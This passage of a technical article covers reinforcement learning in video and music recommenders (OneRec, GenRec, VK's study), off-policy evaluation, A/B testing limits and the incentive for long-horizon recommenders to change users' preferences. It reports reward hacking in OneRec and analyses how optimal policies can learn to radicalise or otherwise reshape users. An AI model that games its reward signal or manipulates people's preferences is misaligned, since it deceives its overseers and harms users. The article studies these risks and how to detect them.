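The main test covered 5% of traffic for one week on Kuaishou and on its sister app, Kuaishou Lite. One group received the generative model's own top choices, and another received the generated candidates that the reward model selected as best. The last column of the table comes from an additional comparison, explained below. LT7 is Kuaishou's seven-day measure of retention.

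| Measure | OneRec alone | OneRec with reward-model selection | With selection, against the old system without stored results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app, Kuaishou | +0.01% | +0.54% | +0.20% |
| Time in the app, Kuaishou Lite | +0.06% | +1.24% | +0.55% |
| LT7, Kuaishou | Not reported | +0.05% | +0.03% |
| LT7, Kuaishou Lite | Not reported | +0.08% | +0.02% |
| Likes, Kuaishou | −2.00% | +2.43% | +0.88% |
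| Likes, Kuaishou Lite | −2.64% | +1.49% | −1.71% |

The team considers a 0.1% change in time spent in the app statistically significant, so the generative model alone roughly matched the old system on that measure. That's impressive for a single model, although people liked fewer videos and followed fewer creators. Clear gains came only when the reward model made the final selection.

The baseline also made OneRec look better than it was. At busy times, Kuaishou's old system saved computing power by showing leftover recommendations from a user's earlier requests. OneRec replaced only these leftover recommendations, which made up about a quarter of the test group's traffic. The last column compares OneRec with a group in which the old system computed every recommendation afresh. In that comparison, most of the extra time in the app disappears, so much of the original gain came from fresher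 recommendations.

The team separately measured how much reinforcement learning contributed, which the test doesn't show. Tuning with the P-Score raised time in the app by 0.26% on Kuaishou and 0.22% on Kuaishou Lite compared with the same kind of model without reinforcement learning, and people also watched more videos. In another experiment, which used the predicted chance of a view as the reward, the benefit shrank as the model generated more candidates, from 0.49% with 32 to 0.38% with 128 and 0.09% with 512. This is probably because a list of 512 already contains good videos without the tuning.

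The P-Score also left out things Kuaishou cared about. Without an additional filter, OneRec showed many more videos from "viral content farms", accounts that mostly repost or recut other people's material. The team reduced the reward for these videos whenever their share exceeded a limit. Their exposure fell by 9.59%, with no noticeable change in watch time.

### OneRec-V2: rewards from real behavior

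In an earlier experiment, when OneRec trained on candidates from its latest version instead of the pre-trained one, the predicted chance of a view rose by 5.61%, but time in the app rose by only 0.04%. The team attributed this to slight reward hacking, meaning that the policy had learned to exploit errors in the reward model.

*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a successor that learns from how users responded to the videos they saw. To avoid favoring long videos, the system compares each viewing with the same user's past viewings of videos of similar length. If a user watches a one-minute video for 45 seconds, at least as long as they watched 80% of those past videos, the score is 0.8. Videos with scores in the top quarter of each training batch get an advantage of +1. Videos that users explicitly disliked get −1, and the system ignores the rest.

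Training on videos that users have seen brings back the mismatch between the policy that recommended the videos and the policy being trained. The log records the probability of a recommendation only when OneRec made it. For videos recommended by the older system, the probability is unknown, and OneRec-V2 sets the importance weight to 1, which amounts to no correction. YouTube's researchers instead estimated the missing probabilities.

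Updates can also be unstable when the importance weight is 1. The usual formula multiplies the downward push on a disliked video's token by 1/π, where π is the token's current probability. At a probability of 1%, the multiplier is 100, even though the probability can hardly fall any further. OneRec-V2 limits the multiplier to 1/(1 − π), or about 1.01 here.

The developers compared the two kinds of reward in live tests. All three groups in the table used the new network design, and the changes are relative to the first OneRec on Kuaishou's main app.

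| Reward | Time in the app | Likes | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | +0.269% | +6.552% | +15.472% |
| Real behavior | +0.299% | +2.435% | +0.944% |
| Both | +0.283% | +7.010% | +8.763% |

The differences in time spent in the app are too small to show that real behavior is the better reward, but the choice of reward clearly affected what people did. The reward model, which covers likes and comments as well as viewing, increased likes and comments much more. A reward based mainly on watch time had little effect on comments.

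The results also depended on the source of the training data. When the examples came only from the older system, rewarding real behavior increased time in the app by 0.165% but reduced comments by 4.98%. Once the training data included videos that OneRec had recommended, time in the app rose by 0.227% and comments by 6.39%. Facebook's notification policy had shown a similar pattern.

In another one-week test with 5% of traffic, the complete OneRec-V2 increased time in the app by 0.467% on Kuaishou and 0.741% on Kuaishou Lite, relative to the first version. LT7 rose by 0.069% and 0.034%, respectively. These gains include the effects of a new network design and a longer user history as well as the new reward.

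In a smaller test where OneRec-V2 handled every request, views of "cold-start" videos, which are new and have little or no viewing history, fell by 44.7% on Kuaishou and 36.7% on Kuaishou Lite. Likes, comments and time in the app all rose, so a platform that looked only at engagement would have missed the drop. Over time, the drop could discourage new creators and leave users with less to choose from.

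### How far ahead these systems look

Matveev and colleagues, at the Russian internet company VK, correctly point out that the first OneRec learns from another model's scores and does not optimize long-term reward. Its formula scores each candidate video once, using predicted responses to that video. It ignores what the user does afterwards, so it has no discount factor.

OneRec-V2 learns from real user behavior, so it does more than match a reward model's preferences, but its reward still covers only one video at a time. The paper says that watch time is closely correlated with retention but does not report the strength of the correlation. It also acknowledges that the system follows rules linking short-term and long-term returns instead of directly optimizing long-term value.

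A newer version, *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026), has the same horizon. It uses several specialized copies of the decoder, the part of the model that generates IDs. The decoders share most of their parameters, and each fills a fixed fraction of the candidate list. Only the watch-time decoder uses reinforcement learning. Its reward is the time spent on one video, measured in standard deviations from the user's average over up to 500 earlier videos. If someone watches for 20 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 10, a 35-second viewing earns a reward of 1.5.

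In a seven-day test on Kwai, Kuaishou's app in Brazil, the number of users still active on the seventh day rose by 0.19%, and the measure for new videos rose by 2.09%. The first result is an improvement in retention, which was not part of the reward. The control group used a single copy, and the treatment added copies for sharing and new videos as well as watch time, so the test can't show which change improved retention.

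The table compares the three OneRec systems with Netflix's GenRec, which the next part describes.

| System | What determines the reward | Longer-term outcome in training | Longer-term outcome in the live test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneRec | Predicted responses to one video | None | Seven-day retention |
| OneRec-V2 | Watch time and dislikes for one video | None | Seven-day retention |
| Multi-Decoder OneRec | Relative watch time for one video | None | Users active after 1, 3 and 7 days |
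| Netflix's GenRec | Estimated long-term value of a viewing | Indirect, through proxies | Long-term metrics, not named |

The short horizon comes from the choice of reward, not from GRPO itself. In the two-video example, the misleading video A brings 1.2 minutes of immediate viewing per impression and the honest video B brings 1.0. With immediate viewing as the reward, in a group containing only these two, A gets an advantage of +1 and B gets −1. If the reward is instead minutes over the whole session, 9.7 for A and 11.4 for B, the advantages are reversed.

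A long-term reward is hard to obtain for each of the 512 candidates. A user can watch only one video next, so engineers can't observe what would have followed the other 511. They could use a critic to estimate future return or simulate the rest of the session, as RecoMind does, but errors in the estimate or simulation would affect the policy.

Kuaishou already had RLUR, a method for training on return visits, and Matveev and colleagues' own recommender sums rewards over a sequence of music tracks. Other generative recommenders may train on such outcomes too. But *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most common approach is to reward a candidate for matching the next item in the user's log, which is also a single-step reward.

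### Netflix's cheaper alternative

Netflix's GenRec is designed to favor long-term value without reinforcement learning. It uses a large language model that takes a text description of a member's viewing history as input. The model scores every title in Netflix's catalog in a single pass, whereas OneRec generates semantic IDs. Scoring this way takes less compute than generating candidates token by token and prevents GenRec from recommending titles that Netflix does not have.

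GenRec learns to predict what members chose to watch, with extra weight on viewing that scores well on Netflix's long-term proxies. Other weights balance films, series, games and live events. Li and colleagues warn that training on raw histories could lead the model to favor binge-watching over discovering new titles.

This approach is simple and stable, but it can learn only from what members watched. The published loss also has no importance weights, so titles that appear often in the logs can have too much influence, as in the ten-item simulation.

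In preliminary experiments, GRPO improved on ordinary supervised training, but Netflix postponed it because of the cost. Li and colleagues do not compare GRPO with the weighted training they adopted, so it is unclear how much Netflix lost by postponing GRPO. In offline tests, GenRec ranked titles about 1.6% better than the existing system. Its final training stage used about one-fortieth as many labeled examples, although the language model had already learned a great deal from other Netflix data.

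### Noisy reward models

GRPO can only be as good as its rewards. In *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an existing ranking model at the Chinese online retailer JD.com as the reward model. They tested whether this model was better than the generative recommender at identifying the item a user would choose next.

On average, the reward model ranked the correct item about as well as the generative recommender did. Among 50 candidates, the reward model placed it at position 15.3 and the recommender at 15.8. With 128 candidates, the reward model did slightly worse. It helped substantially only on difficult examples, where the recommender had placed the correct item outside its top third. On those examples, the reward model improved the item's average position from 30.1 to 18.7.

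When the recommender already does well, the candidates often have similar rewards, and the differences between them may be mostly noise. GRPO can amplify this noise because it divides by the standard deviation. For example, rewards of 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.305 produce the same advantages as the 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60 in the earlier table, so a difference of 0.005 would affect training as much as a difference of 0.5.

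Xu and colleagues then trained a recommender on the reward model's scores alone. The average predicted click reward for its top ten items rose from 0.198 to 0.216. But the share of users whose actual next item appeared in that top ten fell from 11.01% to 10.39%, and the share of invalid items rose from 0.08% to 0.89%. The fall in accuracy doesn't prove that the recommendations got worse, since users might have liked items that they never saw, but the increase in invalid items is a clearer problem.

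The solution was to keep training on logged choices and apply GRPO only when the recommender's prediction of the correct item is uncertain and the reward model scores that item clearly higher than unrelated ones. Accuracy then rose to 11.63%, with 0.27% of items invalid. In a live test of about a week, click-through rate rose by 0.27% and time spent by 0.23%. In an earlier test that applied GRPO to every example, neither measure changed significantly, although the two tests ran at different times and had different control groups.

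### Too little signal, and the wrong penalties

Rewarding only an exact match with the user's next logged item avoids a noisy reward model, but it leaves most examples without any signal. Chen and colleagues in Hong Kong had their model generate 16 candidates for each training example. The logged item was among them for only 11% to 42% of examples, depending on the dataset. For the rest, all 16 candidates received zero reward and therefore zero advantage, so the model learned nothing about which items were better.

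When the logged item does appear, the other 15 candidates count as wrong, even if the user would have liked them. For example, black printer ink may be a sensible suggestion for many people who buy office supplies, but it is rarely the next thing they buy. Training therefore penalizes it repeatedly, which also lowers its score for similar customers, including those about to buy ink.

On the office-supplies dataset, GRPO improved the order of the top ten results, but the share of users whose next item appeared among the first 500 fell from 52.84% to 47.69%. Both effects occurred to some degree on all five datasets. Removing the penalties eliminated the loss but also the improvement at the top. Adding a training term that preserves the original order of items outside the group of 16 worked better. It recovered 4.4 of the 5.1 percentage points lost and kept the improvement.

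These experiments used Amazon reviews and a fairly small language model, with no live tests. OneRec may suffer less from this problem, because its reward model can recognize several good candidates for the same user. But Chen and colleagues point out that the best-performing OneRec also supplies candidates, since it generates 512 videos for the reward model to pick from. Tests of only the first ten results could therefore miss a decline that matters in practice. Chen and colleagues cite one such case at the Chinese retailer Taobao, where a generative recommender passes 1,500 candidates to a ranking model. Its developers found only a marginal gain from reinforcement learning and have not deployed it.

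## Testing whether long-term value has increased

A platform can judge a new recommender by estimating from old logs how users would have responded, or by showing the new recommendations to some users and measuring what they do. Estimating from logs takes few resources and affects no users, so engineers can use it to decide which of many candidate policies to test live.

### Estimating a policy's value from old logs

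The logs contain no responses to recommendations that the old system never made. Three standard estimators handle these missing responses differently. They are easiest to explain when each user gets a single recommendation.

The direct method uses a reward model. It predicts the reward r̂ of every item the new policy π might recommend, and averages over users:

value = average of Σ_b π(b|s) · r̂(s, b)

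Estimates from a reward model have low variance, but they are wrong wherever the model is wrong. Such errors are most likely for items that the old system rarely showed.

Inverse propensity scoring uses the rewards that users actually produced, each multiplied by the importance weight w = π(a|s)/β(a|s):

value = average of w · r

Importance sampling needs no reward model, but it fails if the platform misestimates the behavior policy's probabilities, β. A few large weights can also make its estimates very noisy.

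The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method and uses the weighted logs to correct the reward model's errors:

value = average of [ Σ_b π(b|s) · r̂(s, b) + w · (r − r̂(s, a)) ]

Suppose the old system showed the misleading video A to 80% of users and the honest video B to 20%, and the new policy would reverse these shares. Sessions average 9.7 minutes with A and 11.4 with B, so the new policy's true value is 0.2 × 9.7 + 0.8 × 11.4 = 11.06 minutes. The table shows what each estimator gives with plenty of data.

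| Mistake | Direct method | Inverse propensity scoring | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.06 | 11.06 | 11.06 |
| The reward model predicts 10 minutes for B | 9.94 | 11.06 | 11.06 |
| The platform thinks the old system showed B to only 10 users in 100 | 11.06 | 19.96 | 11.06 |
| Both | 9.94 | 19.96 | 12.18 |

The doubly robust estimate is correct if either the reward model or the behavior probabilities are correct, but not if both are wrong.

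Long-term value is harder to estimate because the weights again multiply from step to step. Suppose the old system chose at random between two videos at every step, and the new policy always picks a particular one, so each matching choice has a probability ratio of 2. About one in 1,024 logged sessions of ten videos would match the new policy at every step. Each of those sessions gets a weight of 1,024, and the rest get a final weight of 0. If there were 100,000 logged sessions, about 98 would determine the estimate for the tenth step. With 20 steps, only about one session in a million would match.

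Capping the importance weights reduces noise but introduces bias. The doubly robust estimator helps more, because it multiplies only the model's errors by the large weights. The direct method uses no weights, but it must predict whole sessions, and an early mistake affects every later prediction.

### VK's offline study

Matveev and colleagues at VK used all three estimators on Yambda-5B, a public music dataset with five billion user interactions. They held out the last week for testing and trained on the rest.

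They train their recommender with REINFORCE, as YouTube did, but multiply the ratios for up to ten consecutive tracks instead of keeping only the first. They cap the product at 0.5. A cap below 1 still works because they divide by the total weight in each batch, so only the relative sizes of the weights matter.

A trained user feedback model simulates listeners by predicting, from a listener's history and a new track, whether the listener will like the track and what fraction of it they will play. Repeating this track by track simulates a whole session, as in RecoMind. Likes are hard to predict because listeners liked only 1.13% of tracks. The model scored 0.24 on a standard measure of how well a model picks out rare cases, compared with about 0.01 for guessing.

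The researchers compared their policy with two supervised models that had the same network, data and training time. The table gives the estimated discounted return per session. The actual average in the test logs was 0.5855.

| Policy | Direct method | Inverse propensity scoring | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to imitate the old recommender | 0.5279 | 1.3065 | 0.6046 |
| Trained on liked or fully played tracks | 0.5384 | 1.3317 | 0.6184 |
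| REINFORCE with ten-step weights | 0.5395 | 1.4677 | 0.6306 |

REINFORCE ranks first under all three estimators, but its lead over the second model is 0.2%, 10% or 2%, depending on the estimator. The first row gives a rough check on the estimators' accuracy, because a model that imitates the old recommender should earn about what the old recommender earned. The inverse propensity scoring estimate is more than twice that amount, probably because the researchers had to estimate the old recommender's probabilities. The doubly robust estimate is only 3% too high, but that error is still larger than REINFORCE's 2% lead. The ranking may still be right, since errors that affect all three policies equally would cancel out, but the results don't include margins of error.

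The multi-step weights themselves raised the doubly robust estimate slightly, from 0.6250 with one ratio to 0.6306 with ten, but it fell slightly with fifteen. The estimates differed more on the effect of the cap. Raising the cap from 0.5 to 10 left the doubly robust estimate at 0.6306 but cut the inverse propensity estimate to 1.1611, below that of the imitation-only model, so an engineer could reach opposite conclusions about the same policy depending on the estimator.

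Matveev and colleagues also had the system simulate several possible continuations, each eight tracks long, and recommend the first track of the best one. Predicted returns rose with the number of simulations. The researchers acknowledge that this increase is not independent evidence of better recommendations, because the same feedback model both chose the continuations and scored them.

All of these results are offline, meaning that no listener heard a track that the new policy chose. Matveev and colleagues call this their study's main limitation.

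Other researchers hope to replace live tests with simulated users based on large language models. *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that browse a mock film site, remember what they have seen and leave when simulated fatigue sets in. The agents clicked least on random suggestions and more on those from better recommenders, but the click rate for the best recommender was 45%, 29% or 54%, depending on which language model simulated the user. Such agents might help to rank recommenders, but they can't yet show how much real people's behavior would change, let alone over months.

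### Live A/B tests and very small gains

In an A/B test, a platform randomly assigns some users to the new system and others to the old one, so the two groups are alike on average in age, free time and everything else. If their outcomes differ by more than chance would normally produce, the difference can be attributed to the new system.

Kuaishou's researchers often treat very small differences as important. *KuaiFormer* (2024) counts a rise of about 0.1% in watch time as significant, and *Coarse-to-fine Dynamic Uplift Modeling for Real-time Video Recommendation* (2024) sets the threshold for retention at around 0.01%. *CREAD* (2024) reports that a typical new algorithm on Kwai increases watch time by 0.1% to 0.2%.

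Such small effects are measurable because the groups are so large. If the standard deviation of time spent equals its mean, the standard error of the difference between two groups of n users is about √(2/n) of the mean. With 20 million users per group, or 5% of Kuaishou's 400 million daily users, that is 0.03%, so the margin of error is about ±0.06%. With 100,000 users per group, the margin would be ±0.9%, and a gain of 0.1% would be too small to detect. Published intervals fit this estimate. In a seven-day test on 5% of Kuaishou's traffic, *SWIM* (2026) found a 0.351% gain in app time, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.27% to 0.42%.

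The gains also matter commercially. Kuaishou's users spend over two hours a day in the app, so a 0.1% increase is about 7 seconds per person a day but roughly 800,000 hours a day in total. A hundred such improvements would add over 10%. For an individual user, however, 7 seconds is almost no evidence that the service has become better. Not all platforms treat gains this small as meaningful. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* reports that the platform's product team required a 1% change in total view time.

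A published gain is also weaker evidence if many other tests went unpublished. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop of 26 experts that included people from 15 online platforms and four universities. It reports that large platforms run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year. If 10,000 changes that had no effect were tested at the usual two-sided 5% significance level, about 250 would show a significant gain by chance.

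### Why a week is too short

Experiments typically last between three days and three months, according to Sigerson and colleagues. Users can respond more strongly or more weakly at first than they do later. In *Novelty and Primacy*, Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) use "novelty" for interest in something new that wears off and "primacy" for engagement that grows over time. When Pinterest tested notification badges, daily users rose by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%.

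Retention is especially slow to respond. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily users takes around a month to reach half its final size. If the effect keeps closing half the remaining gap each month, a change that will eventually add 0.1% to daily users will have added about 0.05% after one month, 0.075% after two and 0.088% after three.

| Time since the start | Share of the final effect | Gain in daily users |
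|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 15% | 0.015% |
| 2 weeks | 28% | 0.028% |
| 1 month | 50% | 0.050% |
| 3 months | 88% | 0.088% |
| 6 months | 98% | 0.098% |

The retention gain in the *SWIM* test was 0.048%, with an interval from 0.01% to 0.09%. A week-long test with a margin that wide would miss a gain of 0.015%. A short test also leaves out people who don't open the app that week, and they may react differently from daily users.

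Many practitioners still think a short test usually shows whether a change will help or hurt in the long term. Researchers at Netflix reviewed 200 tests and found that the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of them. However, two months is still fairly short, and Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence on longer periods is scarce.

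The known exceptions often involve the quality of content, which is where short-term engagement and long-term value are most likely to conflict:

- YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group.
- Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users, including those against clickbait. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts and other items, but after two years they were less active overall.
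- Facebook also began sending only the more relevant notifications. Time spent fell at first but was higher after a year.

A platform that decided after a few weeks would have made the wrong choice in all three cases, even by its own measure of engagement.

### How Google measured what users learn

Running a test for longer does not by itself show whether users have changed. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied whether people who see poor ads on Google's search page learn to ignore ads, which they call "ads blindness". If one group sees more ads than the other, that difference alone affects its clicks every day. Seasonal changes and other updates to the site can shift this direct effect, and the shift can be larger than the effect of users' slowly changing habits.

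The solution was to give both groups the same treatment again at the end:

1. Before the test, both groups see the usual ads, which confirms that they behave alike.
2. For about three months, one group sees the usual ads and the other gets the new treatment.
3. Both groups then see the usual ads. Any remaining difference must come from what users learned during the previous months.

Suppose the second group saw twice as many ads. When both groups go back to the usual ads, the first group clicks on 2.0% of them and the second on 1.9%. Both groups now see the same ads, so the extra ads must have made people about 5% less willing to click.

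This comparison can only be made after the treatment ends. To follow the change as it happened, the researchers each day picked a new group of users who otherwise saw the usual ads and gave them the new treatment for that day only. On any given day, this group and the long-term group saw the same kind of ads, so a difference in their clicks reflected the long-term group's earlier experience.

*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold et al., 2015) reports on ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. After each change, users' willingness to click moved gradually toward a new level, along a roughly exponential curve. The paper attributes this to the quality of the ads users had seen or clicked before, measured by the ads' relevance and the quality of the pages they linked to. One weakness is that Google identified users by browser cookies, and people who keep their cookies for months may be unusual.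 Hohnhold and colleagues doubt that this explains the results, because it would not account for the consistent link with ad quality.

The work changed Google's products. In 2011, Google gave more weight to users' satisfaction after a click when choosing which ads to show. It later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which the researchers say benefited both users and the business. Showing more ads can reduce total clicks in the long run. For example, if extra ads bring 10% more clicks at first but users become 12% less willing to click, total clicks fall by about 3% (1.10 × 0.88 ≈ 0.97).

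Returning both groups to the same algorithm after a test does not give them the same recommendations, because the recommender learned during the test and the groups' histories now differ. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports an experiment in which a week-long campaign altered at most one in 400 of the videos that a platform recommended to users. Total use rose by about 2% that week and night-time use by nearly 15%, and engagement stayed higher for several weeks. The recommender had adapted to the campaign, so the lasting increase does not show that users' habits or tastes had changed. To measure such changes, the platform would have to show both groups the same videos, chosen without using their histories.

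### Holdout groups

A platform can also leave a small random group on the old system after launching the new one. *KuaFu* (2026) describes a recommender that was changed to summarize two years of each user's behavior instead of one, and to refresh the summary weekly instead of monthly. The company rolled out the change over four weeks, then kept 5% of users on the old version for another ten months, much longer than most published recommender tests last. Sales were 1.37% higher with the new system, with a confidence interval from 0.71% to 2.03%.

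A platform can measure the combined effect of many launches by keeping a holdout group that receives none of them over a period. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes such a group at Facebook, which he used to study the effects of advertising over nine years. A combined holdout can show that a year of launches produced less than the sum of their individually measured gains, but not which launch was responsible.

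Holdouts require engineers to maintain the old system and leave some users without improvements. The comparison can also change over time because the new system keeps changing. If the old system trains on data that the new one generates, the holdout group no longer shows what would have happened without the launch.

### Better service or changed tastes

Even a perfect year-long experiment would show only that the new recommender increased engagement. Engagement could have risen because the recommender found what people already wanted, or because people came to want what it could easily supply.

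Suppose two users each have a taste of 0.9 for documentaries and 0.3 for prank videos, and their engagement equals their taste for the videos in their feed. Good documentaries are scarce and prank videos are plentiful.

| | Taste for documentaries | Taste for pranks | Feed | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both users before | 0.9 | 0.3 | Half of each | 0.6 |
| First user after a year | 0.9 | 0.3 | All documentaries | 0.9 |
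| Second user after a year | 0.3 | 0.9 | All pranks | 0.9 |

Engagement rose by 50% for both users, but the first is better served, while the second's tastes have changed. Both probably return more often too, and both might give what they watch five stars. As with the chess videos, no one could tell, even from detailed logs, whether the second user's tastes had changed.

A larger or longer test of engagement can't show whether long-term value has increased, because engagement doesn't measure what people wanted or what they would have wanted without the new system. The platform can compare the two by also measuring what people want in both the treatment and control groups.

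| Measurement | If the new system serves people better | If it has moved their tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a random sample what they want to see, before and after the test | Answers change no more than in the control group, and the feed fits the first answers better | Answers move toward what the feed supplied |
| Show both groups the same videos, chosen without their histories | Both groups respond alike | The treatment group responds more to the plentiful kind |
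| Record what people choose in searches or on other services | Choices resemble the control group's | Choices follow the feed |
| Repeat these measurements months after both groups return to the same system | Still no difference | The difference persists or gradually fades |

People can be glad to have discovered chess or documentaries, so a difference on these measures would not show that the change was bad. The platform would also need to ask users whether they welcome or regret the change, and compare their use with the goals they stated before the test.

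Survey measurements are also much less precise than counts of minutes. If 10,000 people in each group answer a yes-or-no question and split evenly, the margin of error for the difference between the groups is about 1.4 percentage points. A platform that can detect a 0.1% rise in viewing time could therefore miss a change in what 1% of users want.

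## When a longer horizon rewards changing the user's preferences

In the last example, the platform gained as much from a user whose tastes moved toward prank videos as from one who got more documentaries. If good documentaries are too scarce to fill a feed, changing the user's taste may be the easier way to raise engagement. Whether a reinforcement learning system learns to do this depends on the reward, the horizon and the data.

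### Four conditions

A longer horizon gives a recommender an incentive to shift preferences when four things are true together:

1. Recommendations can change what the user wants.
2. The reward for later recommendations depends on what the user wants by then.
3. The horizon is long enough for the higher rewards after the change to outweigh what the change cost.
4. The training data link the earlier recommendations to the higher rewards that followed.

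The second condition holds for almost any reward based on behavior, because a click counts the same whether the user has liked the topic for ten years or ten days.

The algorithm can learn to change users' preferences even if it has no representation of preferences, as long as users with certain histories bring higher returns and some recommendations make those histories more likely.

### How long the horizon has to be

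Suppose a recommender can show a user item A or item B at every step. A earns a reward of 1.0 each time. B earns only 0.8 for the first n steps, but by then the user has developed a taste for it, and it earns 1.2 from then on. If the steps continue indefinitely, the discounted returns are

A: 1/(1 − γ)

B: (0.8 + 0.4γⁿ)/(1 − γ)

so B wins when γⁿ exceeds 0.5. If the recommender instead adds up rewards over H steps without discounting, B earns 0.8n + 1.2(H − n). This is more than A's total when H exceeds 2n.

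| Steps until the user's taste has changed | B wins if γ exceeds | Without discounting, B wins if the horizon exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 steps |
| 10 | 0.933 | 20 steps |
| 100 | 0.993 | 200 steps |
| 1,000 | 0.9993 | 2,000 steps |

YouTube's 2019 recommender counted rewards over 4 to 10 hours, so a change like this would have to be complete within 5 hours to increase total reward. Kuaishou's RLUR has a discount factor of 0.95 per session. With the same ratio of reward lost to reward gained, a change could take up to 13 sessions and still increase the total, which is less than two weeks for anyone who opens the app daily. On these figures, neither system would be rewarded much for a shift in political outlook that takes months. But a horizon of hours can still reward briefer changes, such as a change in mood or a craving for the next episode.

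Whether B earns the higher discounted return depends on the ratio of its losses to its gains as well as on the horizon. It does when γⁿ exceeds c/(c + g), where n is the number of steps the change takes, c is the reward lost per step during the change, and g is the reward gained per step afterwards. The table shows the result for n = 100.

| Reward lost per step during the change | Reward gained per step afterwards | B wins if γ exceeds |
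|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.999 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.993 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.976 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Changing a user's preferences in a way that eventually raises engagement, and loses none along the way, increases the discounted return at any positive discount factor, although at 0.9 a gain 100 steps away adds almost nothing. The changes most likely to increase the return are therefore those that lose little engagement while they are under way, and users and engineers are also least likely to notice these changes.

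To learn that changing a user's preferences raises engagement, the system must be able to detect the effect in its data. Suppose one extra recommendation of B raises a user's later engagement by 0.4 minutes in total, and later engagement has a standard deviation of 10 minutes. That effect is too small to detect in one user's log. With 10,000 logged cases that include the extra recommendation and 10,000 that don't, far fewer than big platforms log, the standard error of the difference is 0.14 minutes, so the effect is almost three times as large as the error.

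A change that happens only after an unbroken run of B's is much harder to learn. If earlier recommenders showed B a tenth of the time, independently at each step, a run of ten would appear in about one in ten billion ten-step sequences. YouTube's REINFORCE recommender would probably miss the change, because its one-step correction undervalues plans that need several recommendations in a row. Q-learning could find it if the state records how many B's the user has just seen in a row.

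### Tracing the incentive in a diagram

No platform knows the costs and gains in this example precisely. Causal influence diagrams allow an analyst to look for the incentive without them. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, apply the method to a system that chooses posts to earn clicks. Arrows in the diagram run from causes to effects, and two routes lead from the system's decision to its reward:

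posts → clicks

posts → user's opinions → clicks

A recommender can get more clicks in two ways. The intended way is to show people posts that suit them. It can also show them posts that change their opinions, since their opinions affect what they click on.

Everitt and colleagues say that a system has an "instrumental control incentive" on the user's opinions if it can affect its reward by changing them. Suppose a user clicks on 10% of the usual posts, but would click on 12% of the same posts if the user held the opinions that a month of inflammatory posts would have produced. Only the opinions differ, so the extra two percentage points measure what the system could gain by changing them. The formal definition requires such a difference under every optimal policy.

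Everitt and colleagues prove that the arrows alone show whether the incentive is possible, so an analyst doesn't need to run the thought experiment. If no chain of arrows runs from the decision through the user's opinions to the reward, the incentive can't exist. If there is such a chain, some set of numbers consistent with the diagram produces the incentive. A diagram can therefore rule the incentive out, but it can't confirm that a real system has it or show how strong it is. The analysis can also be wrong if the analyst is mistaken about what causes what.

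A myopic recommender's reward includes only the click on the current post, so later changes in the user's opinions don't affect it. With a longer horizon, later clicks also count, so those changes can affect the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, draw a causal diagram of this effect for a recommender that makes many decisions, and they also simulate one that learns to polarize its users.

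One way to remove the path from changed opinions to reward is to reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The system then gains nothing by changing the user's opinions, but it is still rewarded for choosing posts that suit the original ones. Path-specific objectives generalize this idea.

The prediction has to leave out the effect of earlier posts, which is difficult when reward models, like the one in RecoMind, take the user's recent history as input. If a month of inflammatory posts changes what the user clicks on, the history changes and so does the prediction, so the posts still affect the reward through the history. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it on its own.

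### Scoring with preferences that have changed

If a recommender can change what a user wants, its designers have to decide which version of the user's preferences it should satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) extends the Markov decision process to make this choice explicit. In the extended version, the reward for a recommendation depends on the user's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions.

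In their main example, a system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Under Bob's initial preferences, being left alone is worth 10 per step and seeing a conspiracy theory is worth −100. But one exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each further one is worth 100. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy theories yields −100 + 100 = 0, compared with 20 for leaving him alone. Over three steps, it yields 100, compared with 30. Over an infinite horizon, it yields more than leaving him alone when the discount factor γ exceeds 0.55.

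Nearly all of that reward comes from Bob after he has come to believe conspiracy theories. Before his preferences changed, he would not have wanted the system to show him such content, even if he would later believe it. Carroll and colleagues call this objective "real-time reward" because it scores each step by the user's preferences at that time. They argue that recommenders trained on engagement implicitly use it, since each click reflects what the user wants when they click.

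The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Carroll and colleagues prove that if a shift is permanent, and the best average reward after it is higher than the best average without it, then every optimal policy causes the shift once the horizon is long enough. Intuitively, causing the shift sacrifices reward only once, while the gain keeps accumulating. The proof covers a simple setting with two possible states of mind and no randomness. It doesn't apply to tastes that fade when the recommendations stop, and it concerns only optimal policies, which a real system may never find.

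The same numbers can also describe a change that many people would welcome. In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she wants the nudges, even when she is tired. The rewards and transitions are the same as Bob's, so no general formula that uses only those can favor nudging Diana and leaving Bob alone. Similarly, item B could be a language course or a stream of outrage, and the numbers would be the same.

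Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table shows what the best policy does under each objective in two cases. In the first, Bob starts with his original preferences. In the second, clickbait earns more reward at first but disillusions the user.

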